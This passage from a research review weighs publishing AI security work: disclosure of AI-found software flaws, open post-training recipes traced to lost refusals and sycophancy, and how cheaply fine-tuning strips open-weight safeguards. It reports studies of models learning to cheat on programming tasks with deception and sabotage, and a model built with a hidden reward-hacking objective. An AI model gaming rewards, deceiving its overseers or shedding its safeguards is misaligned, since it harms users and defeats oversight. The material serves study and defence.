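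The same project gave an early sign that checking a model's findings can take longer than producing them. Mythos Preview also made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far too slow to use and does not break the full cipher. The model took about a week to find it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

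### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Unlike HAWK, most flawed software is already in use when someone finds the flaw. The finder usually warns the maker before publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure, and commonly allows 90 days for a fix. This deadline gives the maker time to act and a reason to hurry.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), argue that this works under three conditions. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maker must patch it before someone else finds it, and attackers must need a fairly long time to turn a released patch into an attack. Attackers develop such attacks by comparing the old and new versions of the program, since the change often reveals the flaw. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet, because many people can now find the same flaw cheaply, and the time from patch to attack has fallen from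 days or weeks to hours.

Landolt and colleagues suggest giving defenders a new AI model before anyone else gets it. In their mathematical model, attackers need only a working attack, while defenders have to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. Attackers keep this advantage if both sides receive the AI model at once, but early access gives defenders a temporary lead. The estimates of AI ability come from a panel of language models, so the work is better evidence for giving defenders a lead than for how long that lead should last.

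In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Mosk studied Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic does not allow to use its models. The American firms' disclosures of flaws rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. Mosk found no sign that the American firms took longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

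The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms were disclosing many more flaws that attackers weren't using. The number of exploited flaws did not detectably change relative to large firms outside China. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate change in attacks, but it does rule out a doubling. Mosk's results therefore support the optimistic view of publishing software flaws, at least for rich companies with large security teams.

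### The backlog of 2026

Mosk could measure only the flaws that firms had disclosed. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Many of the rest may still be unrepaired.

The problem is easier to see in open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic reports some of its findings to them and publishes running totals. Coopersmith, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

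| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of vulnerabilities with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic had also found nearly 33,000 more candidates that it had not reported. It says human checking is the limiting step, and warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

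VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the lower figure counts entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the higher one counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about software flaws.

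Some of the delay comes from bad reports. Of 34 published reports that Anthropic's scanner produced for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. Since late October, they have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, not privately, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Better filtering can help. Wolf and Cochran, in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

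A 12% patch rate would be just below the worked example's break-even value of 0.14. The comparison is rough, because many patches are still in progress and some flaws matter far more than others. But it shows how a flaw that would be easy to fix on its own can become dangerous to publish when it arrives with thousands of others.

Keeping quiet may not be safe for long either. VulnCheck found several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and says that the security firm AISLE had found and fixed one flaw in OpenSSL, a common encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. If defenders are finding the same flaws independently, attackers with similar tools probably can too. Raising $a$ from 0.5 to 0.9 in the worked example cuts the attackers' gain from 10 units to 2, and the break-even value of $f$ from 0.14 to about 0.03. AI can therefore reduce both the benefit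 of publication, by overwhelming the people who write fixes, and the harm it does.

For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash in its ledger before it releases the details. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from those details. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can check that they match.

### The 2020 conclusion after six years

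Shevlane and Dafoe compared AI with computer security, which they described as a field where programmers could often patch a flaw within weeks and the patch removed it completely. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a patch removes the flaw completely, at least when AI writes the patch. They asked AI systems to attack and to repair software with flaws whose solutions were not public. Repair scores were higher in two of the five test environments, and attack scores were higher in the other three. A different attack succeeded in 92 of 524 tests run after a defender had stopped the first one.

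Heldt and colleagues chose software they knew well and scored attacks and repairs by different criteria, so their results are weak evidence about the overall balance between attackers and defenders. They are better evidence of who can attack. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the same series as the one Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, scored 0.59 on attacks, while the best closed model tested scored 0.60. Keeping a flaw secret offers less protection when anyone can download a model with a fair chance of exploiting it.

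The gap that Shevlane and Dafoe described between AI and computer security has probably narrowed, mainly because computer security has become harder. Their reason for pessimism about AI also applies less to the misuse that now worries governments most. An AI-assisted attack on a power company exploits software, which engineers can patch, rather than a social habit. For open-weight models, the stronger reason for pessimism, which Shevlane and Dafoe did not discuss, is that developers cannot repair downloaded copies.

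### Alignment recipes and removal methods

The security value of an alignment recipe is less obvious than that of a software flaw because a recipe is not itself an attack. The groups most likely to misuse one have a capable model and enough computers to train it, but lack the expertise to design the training. People who only want to remove an open-weight model's safeguards gain much less from a recipe, as the Llama case showed.

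Defenders gain if the recipe helps them build safer models. The large developers may already have something as good, so smaller developers and academic researchers would probably benefit most. How much they benefit depends on what they do with the recipe. The improvement is easier to spread than Shevlane and Dafoe's argument about social habits would suggest. If one large developer adopts a better method, everyone who uses its next model benefits without installing anything or changing their behaviour.

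The case for publication therefore looks stronger for a recipe that mainly improves refusals or honesty than for one that mainly makes a model better at carrying out long tasks. Many recipes do both, but a developer can sometimes separate the parts and apply Whittlestone and Ovadya's distinction between what to release, when and to whom. It might publish its principles and test results at once, share the full training data with outside researchers, and delay releasing the settings most useful for building a capable agent.

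The case for publishing a safety-removal method is much weaker. Developers have known for years that people can remove safeguards from open-weight models, so another demonstration adds little warning, and $f$ is close to zero once the weights are public. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) similarly argues that, across AI security, another paper on attacks may be worth less than a stronger defence once researchers understand the threat well. Releasing ready-made tools is worse than publishing papers, because tools extend the Goldilocks zone to people with almost no expertise.

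An important exception is a model whose weights have not yet been released. Its developer can use a new removal method to test the model, then strengthen the safeguards or decide against the release, so $f$ could be close to 1 for that model. But a private report gives the developer the same benefit, and the researcher can tell other developers privately too. The public needs to know how easily the safeguards were removed, which the researcher can publish without explaining how to do it.

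## What open post-training recipes have given alignment research

Most of the evidence on whether publishing recipes helps defenders comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes its training data, code and weights. Outside researchers have used these releases to find faults in Ai2's recipes and to check results from laboratories that keep their recipes secret.

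### What Ai2 released

Ai2 post-trains its models in stages and saves a checkpoint of the weights after each one. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on example answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The final stage is reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that a program can check.

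*Tulu 3* (2024) applied these stages to Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. Ai2 published the post-training data, the code and a checkpoint from every stage, but Meta did not release the data it used to train the original Llama models. Ai2 also trained its own models from scratch and, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), released all their training data, code and logs, along with thousands of intermediate checkpoints.

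Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, in 7B and 32B sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that covers every stage from raw text to finished assistant. It reports that training the 32B reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days, which would cost at most $440,000 at the same rate. Most alignment researchers who use the recipe repeat only one stage, often on a smaller model, so they pay far less.

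The post-training data are called Dolci. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of training settings, reused the version for ordinary chat and counted 2.15 million example answers and 260,000 preference pairs in it. The study discarded nearly 10% of the example answers because they contained missing, empty or malformed messages. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that even a complete release does not let anyone rebuild exactly the same weights. For alignment research, it is enough that similar training produces similar behaviour.

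Ai2's newest releases are smaller or more specialised. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights without post-training. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from the following day, presents a 4B research agent. The alignment studies of autumn 2026 still used Olmo 3. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he never got another big post-training project going there after Olmo 3. Few other organisations publish complete recipes, so much of this research depends on Ai2's plans.

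### Tracing lost refusals to their source

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found that OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning but often complied with them after DPO. Anyone with the final weights could have noticed the compliance, but Goodfire could trace it to DPO because Ai2 had published the checkpoints from before and after that stage.

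Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) then looked for the responsible examples. It measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, and searched 378,000 preference pairs for those whose preferred and rejected answers differed in the same way. In many of the pairs that matched best, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one declined, so the labels appeared to be the wrong way round. Goodfire tried several corrections and repeated the DPO stage after each:

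| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 best-matching pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on the best-matching pairs | 78% |
| Drop the data from four of the 20 models that wrote the answers | 84% |

Removing pairs did not lower the model's mathematics or instruction-following scores, but swapping labels slightly reduced its mathematics score. Searching the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for having a language model judge every pair.

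A second Goodfire team tried to predict such problems before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and measured how much more often each group of concepts appeared in Dolci's preferred answers than in its rejected ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared the actual changes with their predictions, which explained about 90% of the variation for broad concepts and 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of request.

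They had predicted that DPO would weaken refusals of harmful requests, and it did. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests, which is presumably what Ai2 wanted, so the fault came mixed with an improvement. To separate the two, Bhalla and colleagues changed the score that training optimises. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the original model, the ideal result of post-training is

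$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to request $x$, and $r$ is the score. If the score rewards an unwanted trait, training makes that trait more common. The correction replaces $r$ with $r - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait and $\lambda$ sets the size of the deduction. Across four models with 7B to 70B parameters, this correction was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

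The corrections worked less well on narrow habits. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four, including flattery of people with speculative theories in physics, but only the habit of inventing web links to sensitive resources fell by a statistically reliable amount. They had also found habits that few people would have thought to test for. Ai2 (2026) highlights an increased willingness to write fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills the fish in a pond.

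Rosser and Lee have since tested how far this approach extends. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, they trained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 of Ai2's supervised examples and studied seven behaviours, from using bold type to telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several methods to find the examples most responsible for each behaviour, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording about feelings being valid, yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model tell users this less often. Training on programming problems alone increased every behaviour except refusal to some extent.

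Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned an assistant's manner earlier in training, and that almost any chat data will bring it out. Their experiment was a simplified version of Ai2's full process, but some of the same methods worked well when they deliberately added known bad examples to the data. Refusal was the only behaviour they could reliably filter, which agrees with Goodfire's results. Developers therefore have a good chance of repairing refusals by correcting the data, but deleting the examples that seem to show an unwanted behaviour will not always remove it.

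### A fault that reading the data did not reveal

Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with or flattering users when they are wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched for preference pairs that rewarded flattery, the obvious possible cause of the sycophancy. It used a language model as judge and measurements of internal activity, and found very little. Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs reduced the sycophancy only slightly.

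The explanation seems to be how Ai2 made the pairs. For some, a GPT model judged which answer was better. For most, Ai2 used a method called delta learning, taking the preferred answer from a strong model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a much weaker one, Qwen3-0.6B. *Sycophantic Agreement* reports that repeating DPO on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the original increase in sycophancy, while repeating it on only the delta-learning pairs made the model more sycophantic than Ai2's own version.

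If $s_c$ is how often the model that wrote the preferred answers is sycophantic, and $s_r$ is the same rate for the model that wrote the rejected ones, then

$$\log \frac{s_c}{s_r}$$

predicts how sycophantic the trained model will be. The quantity is zero when the two models are equally sycophantic and rises as the stronger one becomes relatively more so. On this account, DPO moves the trained model towards whatever distinguishes the strong model from the weak one, even when the individual answers have nothing to do with flattery.

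This is probably the best argument for publishing recipes as well as data. An inspector could have read all 260,000 pairs and approved them. Outsiders found the likely cause because they also knew which models had written the answers and could repeat the training without part of the data.

Checkpoints from each training stage are useful to researchers even without the training data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares 13 checkpoints from five model families. Ai2's families include separate checkpoints for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, whereas the Qwen and Mistral families have only a starting model and a finished one. Comparisons within those two families can show that post-training changed something but not which stage changed it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares the training stages of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a 3B model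 from Hugging Face.

### More realistic tests for interpretability tools

Researchers use interpretability tools to look for signs of a behaviour inside a model. They often test these tools on models they have given a harmless quirk, usually by training a finished model a little more. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) suspected that adding the quirk this way makes it unrealistically easy to find.

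Researchers used seven training methods to build 61 test models with quirks. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For the most realistic method, they repeated the DPO stage of the 1B version of OLMo 2 with the quirk worked into Ai2's own data. They also adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often.

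One of the tools, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity, led to the quirk being correctly identified in 41% of attempts across the trained models, but in only 11% when the quirk came from the rebuilt DPO stage. These tools may therefore be worse at finding faults that arise during a developer's normal training than published successes on conventional test models suggest.

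Szablewski and colleagues also found an easier substitute that requires no open recipe. They used DPO, a conventional method, to give a model a quirk, then trained a different model on its answers. Quirks in the second model were even harder to find, at 6%. Future researchers may therefore not need Ai2's data for this purpose, although Szablewski and colleagues needed the rebuilt stage to show that the substitute was hard enough. All these models were tiny and their quirks were benign, so the percentages may not apply to deception in a large model.

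### What closed laboratories publish

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. Both companies also issue system cards, which report safety tests and other results for particular models, but they withhold most of their post-training recipes. Some developers release more of theirs. Nvidia, for example, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

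Each kind of release answers some questions and leaves others open:

| What outsiders have | What they can find out | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| A specification and ordinary use of the model | Whether the model behaves as its developer intended | Whether training on the specification is the reason |
| A system card | What the developer's tests found | What the developer didn't test or report |
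| Final weights | What happens inside the model when it refuses or flatters | Which stage of training produced the habit |
| A checkpoint from each stage | Which stage produced it | Which data or choices were responsible |
| Data, code and settings | What happens when one of them changes | Whether a much larger model would respond in the same way |

Character training, which gives an assistant a consistent personality and apparent values, shows how little a specification discloses about the training method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Character Training* that leading companies use it but have not revealed the full details. The researchers therefore developed and published their own version, based on constitutional AI.

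Each of 11 personas had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One persona was sarcastic, another was loving, and another put the flourishing of humanity first. A larger model answered in persona to produce the preferred answers, and the model being trained answered normally to produce the rejected ones. After DPO on these pairs, the model generated 12,000 examples by reflecting on its own character and talking with itself, and was then trained on them.

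Maiya and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models of 4B to 8B parameters. In one experiment, the trained model continued a conversation that the original model had begun in its usual manner. A separate program then classified the continuation by persona, scoring 0.66 to 0.84 out of 1 after the DPO stage alone and 0.86 to 0.95 after the full method. Most personas had little effect on general ability.

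An open post-training recipe gives academics a method they can study and improve, but it can't show whether Anthropic's method works for the same reasons. Publishing a model's principles also doesn't make the model follow them. *Thomson* (2026) describes training a model towards a public constitution that anyone may modify, and calls alignment to it an aspiration rather than a solved problem.

### The case for vetted access

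A laboratory can help outside researchers without publishing its recipe by offering structured access. It lets people it has vetted do things ordinary customers cannot, such as examine a model's internal activity, read its training data or retrain a copy on the laboratory's own computers. The laboratory keeps the files and can withdraw access.

All of the Goodfire studies' work would have been technically possible under such an arrangement, because Goodfire needed two checkpoints, a dataset and permission to retrain. Structured access could also cover frontier models, which no organisation publishes in full. Researchers could learn more about the systems people use most from that access than from a complete recipe for a small model.

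But this kind of access would have to be unusually broad. A researcher who could only query the model or inspect its final weights could not have traced Olmo 3's sycophancy to the way Ai2 made its preference pairs. Retraining also uses processors that the laboratory wants for its own work.

Open recipes also let people do this research without a company having to select them. Goodfire's first study came out of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, *The Model Organism Lottery* out of the London programme LASR Labs, and Rosser and Lee's work out of the exploratory phase of MATS, another training programme. A company granting confidential access would probably give people in short programmes like these low priority. Rosser and Lee didn't need anyone's permission to try a method inspired by Goodfire's on a newer model and report that it mostly failed. A company that controls access may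 also be slow to approve a study that could embarrass it, whereas Ai2 publicised the faults that Goodfire found.

Alignment research doesn't always need open recipes. Maiya and colleagues, for example, worked entirely with models whose original recipes were secret. But some researchers do rely on open models, and they naturally value them highly. In Ai2's *Machine unlearning with Olmo* (2025), Aravind Krishnan of Saarland University says studies like his would be "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like Olmo.

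Companies can also publish a stand-in for something they keep private. Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released an open copy of that model, along with the training data, so others could test their methods on it. This gives outsiders a useful problem with a known answer, but they can investigate only the problems the company chooses to copy.

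### From small open models to frontier models

The best evidence that these results carry over to larger models concerns refusals. Goodfire found that OLMo 2 32B lost more of its refusals during DPO than the 7B version did, and Bhalla and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in models up to 70B. Greater size alone therefore doesn't protect models from bad preference data. Outsiders can't check whether the leading companies' data contain similar errors.

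An attempt to reproduce a result from Anthropic was less reassuring. In 2025 Anthropic reported that training which led a model to cheat on programming tasks also made it deceptive and willing to sabotage work elsewhere. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an open reproduction attempt at the UK government's AI Security Institute, using Olmo 3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, from 7B to 120B. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* summarises the finding that the models consistently learned to cheat but showed the wider misbehaviour inconsistently. Golechha and colleagues accept that it is hard to conclude much from one set of their experiments because rates of misbehaviour were low and error bars were wide.

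The results may differ because Anthropic used its own production training tasks, while the institute used public programming-contest problems. The models also differed, which could matter too. Because Anthropic's tasks are private, outside researchers can't change one element at a time to find out which of them matters. The mismatch is equally a reason to be careful about applying open results to frontier models and about treating Anthropic's result as a general law.

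Methods probably transfer to other models better than measurements do. A frontier developer has no use for the exact percentage by which Goodfire reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2, but it can run the same search on its own preference data. It can also calculate in advance whether the models writing its preferred answers are more sycophantic than those writing the rejected ones. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training methods that made quirks hardest to detect could differ even between two 1B models, so some caution is still needed.

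### The effect on capabilities

Open recipes help people build more capable models. Ai2 designed Olmo 3's post-training recipe to improve mathematics, programming and instruction following, and much of the training data covers these skills. After the launch, Ai2 ran reinforcement learning on the 32B model for another 21 days on 224 processors. According to an update to the launch announcement, *Olmo 3*, this added more than 5 points on a mathematics competition and more than 20 on a test of following precise instructions. Anyone with a similar model and enough processors can now try the same.

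The usual reply is that leading developers learn little from a recipe whose models are still catching up with theirs. That extra training produced Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which roughly matched Qwen 3 32B. Ettinger and colleagues report that it scored 78.1 to Qwen's 70.9 on the 2025 mathematics competition, but 57.5 to 67.3 on a set of difficult science questions. Ai2 had used Qwen models to write much of its preference data. Qwen 3 had been available for about eight months by then, so someone who only wanted a capable model could have downloaded it.

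This reply is convincing about the frontier and casual users. It is less convincing about a well-funded group that has its own base model but no experience of post-training, because that group would not have learned how to train an assistant from Qwen's weights. Some published alignment studies also describe how to make training go wrong deliberately. Maiya and colleagues included a persona that gives subtly harmful advice, and they restricted access to the weights they considered risky.

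Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that fully open models need to perform competitively, not just replicate models from six to twelve months earlier. Ai2 could contribute less to capabilities by publishing only recipes for models that are well out of date, but a weak model may not show the behaviour alignment researchers want to study. For example, the UK institute could study cheating only in models capable enough to learn from programming problems.

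Another option is to publish only the parts of a recipe that concern safety. Researchers could then have found the mislabelled pairs behind OLMo 2's lost refusals, provided the developer had recognised those pairs as relevant to safety. But they could not have explained Olmo 3's sycophancy, which seems to have come from a general method for improving the model overall.

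## Whether safeguards last once model weights are public

Goodfire made OLMo 2 refuse more harmful requests by correcting mistakes in Ai2's preference data, but anyone who downloads the model can train it to refuse fewer. Tamper resistance is how much effort an attacker who has a model's weights needs to remove a safeguard. Researchers mostly measure it by fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, and count the steps, examples or dollars an attacker needs. (In one step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights change slightly.) *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Developers can therefore only hope to make removal too much trouble for attackers.

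### Why refusals are easy to undo

Most of the information in a model comes from pretraining, the initial training on bulk text. Refusal training comes later and mostly changes whether the model answers, not what information it contains. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison usually still contains the relevant chemistry.

The formula given earlier for the ideal result of post-training shows why. It multiplies the original model's probability of each answer, $\pi_0(y \mid x)$, by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose a harmful answer scores $10\beta$ less than a refusal. Training then makes it about 22,000 times less likely, relative to the refusal, than it was before. But the original probability is still a factor in the result, and dividing out the effect of training recovers it:

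$$\pi_0(y \mid x) \propto \pi_*(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training has made the answer rare but hasn't erased it. Real training only approximates this formula, but experiments suggest a similar result. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can bring those abilities back.

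Someone who downloads a model that refuses therefore already has the answers, and has to change only its habit of withholding them.

### What removal costs

Toh and Jain (2026) report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the figure of under $200 given earlier for Llama applied even to a 70-billion-weight version in 2023. Later defences have not raised the price much. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse techniques meant to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues think even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Russinovich (2026) observes in *Fool's Gold* that within days of almost every popular open-weight model's release, somebody publishes a copy with refusals removed.

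*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, and that nobody can recall the weights after release. The report drew on more than 100 experts and had advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Websites that host models can delete dangerous copies, which deters casual misuse, but a determined person can usually find another copy. The report adds that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards. It lists the real-world performance of tamper-resistance techniques as a gap in the evidence, and it makes no policy recommendations.

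Developers cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that year, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

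The $200 figure does not apply to the largest models. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, compared with 140 gigabytes for the Llama model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune such models confine the risk mainly to well-resourced groups. Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that has an interest in the question because it makes the GLM models. The framework also acknowledges that one such group could share its altered copy, and other people would then need only the hardware to run it.

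### Accidents and closed models

People also weaken safeguards by accident. A company might fine-tune a model on its own documents to improve its answers to customers, and the model might then refuse fewer harmful requests. Tse and colleagues report that common, harmless datasets can have this effect. In one experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology quickly disabled a leading defence against questions about biological weapons. The developer's safety tests are weak evidence of how such altered copies behave, and a company that tests only the quality of its model's answers to customers may never notice the change.

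Closed models share part of this problem when their developers let customers fine-tune them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. A closed model's refusals may therefore be no harder to remove than an open model's, but its developer still controls access and can detect the attempt, close the account and delete the altered model.

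### Training a model to resist tampering

The most direct defence is to make safeguards harder to train away. Some methods simulate tampering during training and adjust the model so that the simulated attack does less damage. Others try to make the model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, or to disrupt its internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up.

Researchers who propose these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last for only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Each step can include many examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples, so the gap between the two sets of results is hard to measure, though Casper and colleagues clearly think it is real. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in reproducible and realistic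 evaluation, because studies use different attacks, assumptions and measures. It offers a common set of nine kinds of tampering and applies them to 21 open-weight models.

Many defences fail because they prepare a model for only a narrow range of attacks. Those that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which makes developers reluctant to use them. Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it.

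Developers seem to make little use of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI's gpt-oss report described testing the model before release by fine-tuning it to be harmful. Companies may do more than they report, but outsiders cannot check undisclosed defences.

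As with ciphers, outside researchers have exposed the weak designs by attacking them, which they could do because the inventors had published their methods. If the inventors had kept those methods secret, developers might now be relying on defences that fail after a few hundred training steps.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

If refusal training fails because it leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, a developer could instead prevent the model from learning that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text) per model. The models differed mainly in whether a filter had first removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data.

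The filter searched every document for a list of technical terms, and more than 90% of documents passed. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the ones it classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

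O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not weaken them.

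But 10,000 steps cost very little to run. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $70 at the rate Ai2 assumed for Olmo 3. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They suspect the main obstacle would be finding good training material, since experts would have to collect or write it. The harmless dataset used in these attacks and the related tests together cost more than $200,000. If that is a fair guide, filtering could raise the cost of an attack from tens of dollars to tens of thousands, but nobody yet knows how much material an attacker would need.

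A more basic weakness of the approach is that a model can use a fact it never learned if someone supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. A defence added after training prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker could both supply passages and fine-tune the model. The weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a long project that draws on hundreds of them.

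Filtering also works better on knowledge than on habits. Other researchers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, but their models were not reliably harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or willing to help with a crime without any particular knowledge. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether filtering can separate knowledge that is useful for both attack and defence, as in computer security, and mention an ineffective attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss. An alignment recipe mostly trains habits, so filtering, the most durable known defence, does not protect most of what the recipe produces.

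Official assessments rate filtering highly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) gives the same tenfold advantage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove, and cites *Deep Ignorance* as its example. These assessments are not fully independent of the research they support, because Stephen Casper was a joint first author of *Deep Ignorance*, the first author of *Open Technical Problems*, a lead writer of the Singapore document and a member of the international report's writing group. O'Brien and colleagues mention another team that reached similar conclusions with models of up to 500 million weights, but nobody in these sources had tested the method on a model near the frontier.

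### Making a stripped model unreliable

Russinovich, of Microsoft, assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals. The *Fool's Gold* method trains the model to behave normally until that happens, and then to answer hazardous questions fluently but with a critical mistake. An attacker who cannot tell which answers are wrong would waste time and materials on procedures that fail.

Russinovich tested the method on eight models from five families, using questions about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the standard set in advance. With their refusals removed, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would not work as written. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defence. The comparison matters because some models were already unreliable without it, including gpt-oss-20b, which gave fatally flawed answers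 45% of the time. Another language model, GPT-4.1, did most of the judging, with some checks by people.

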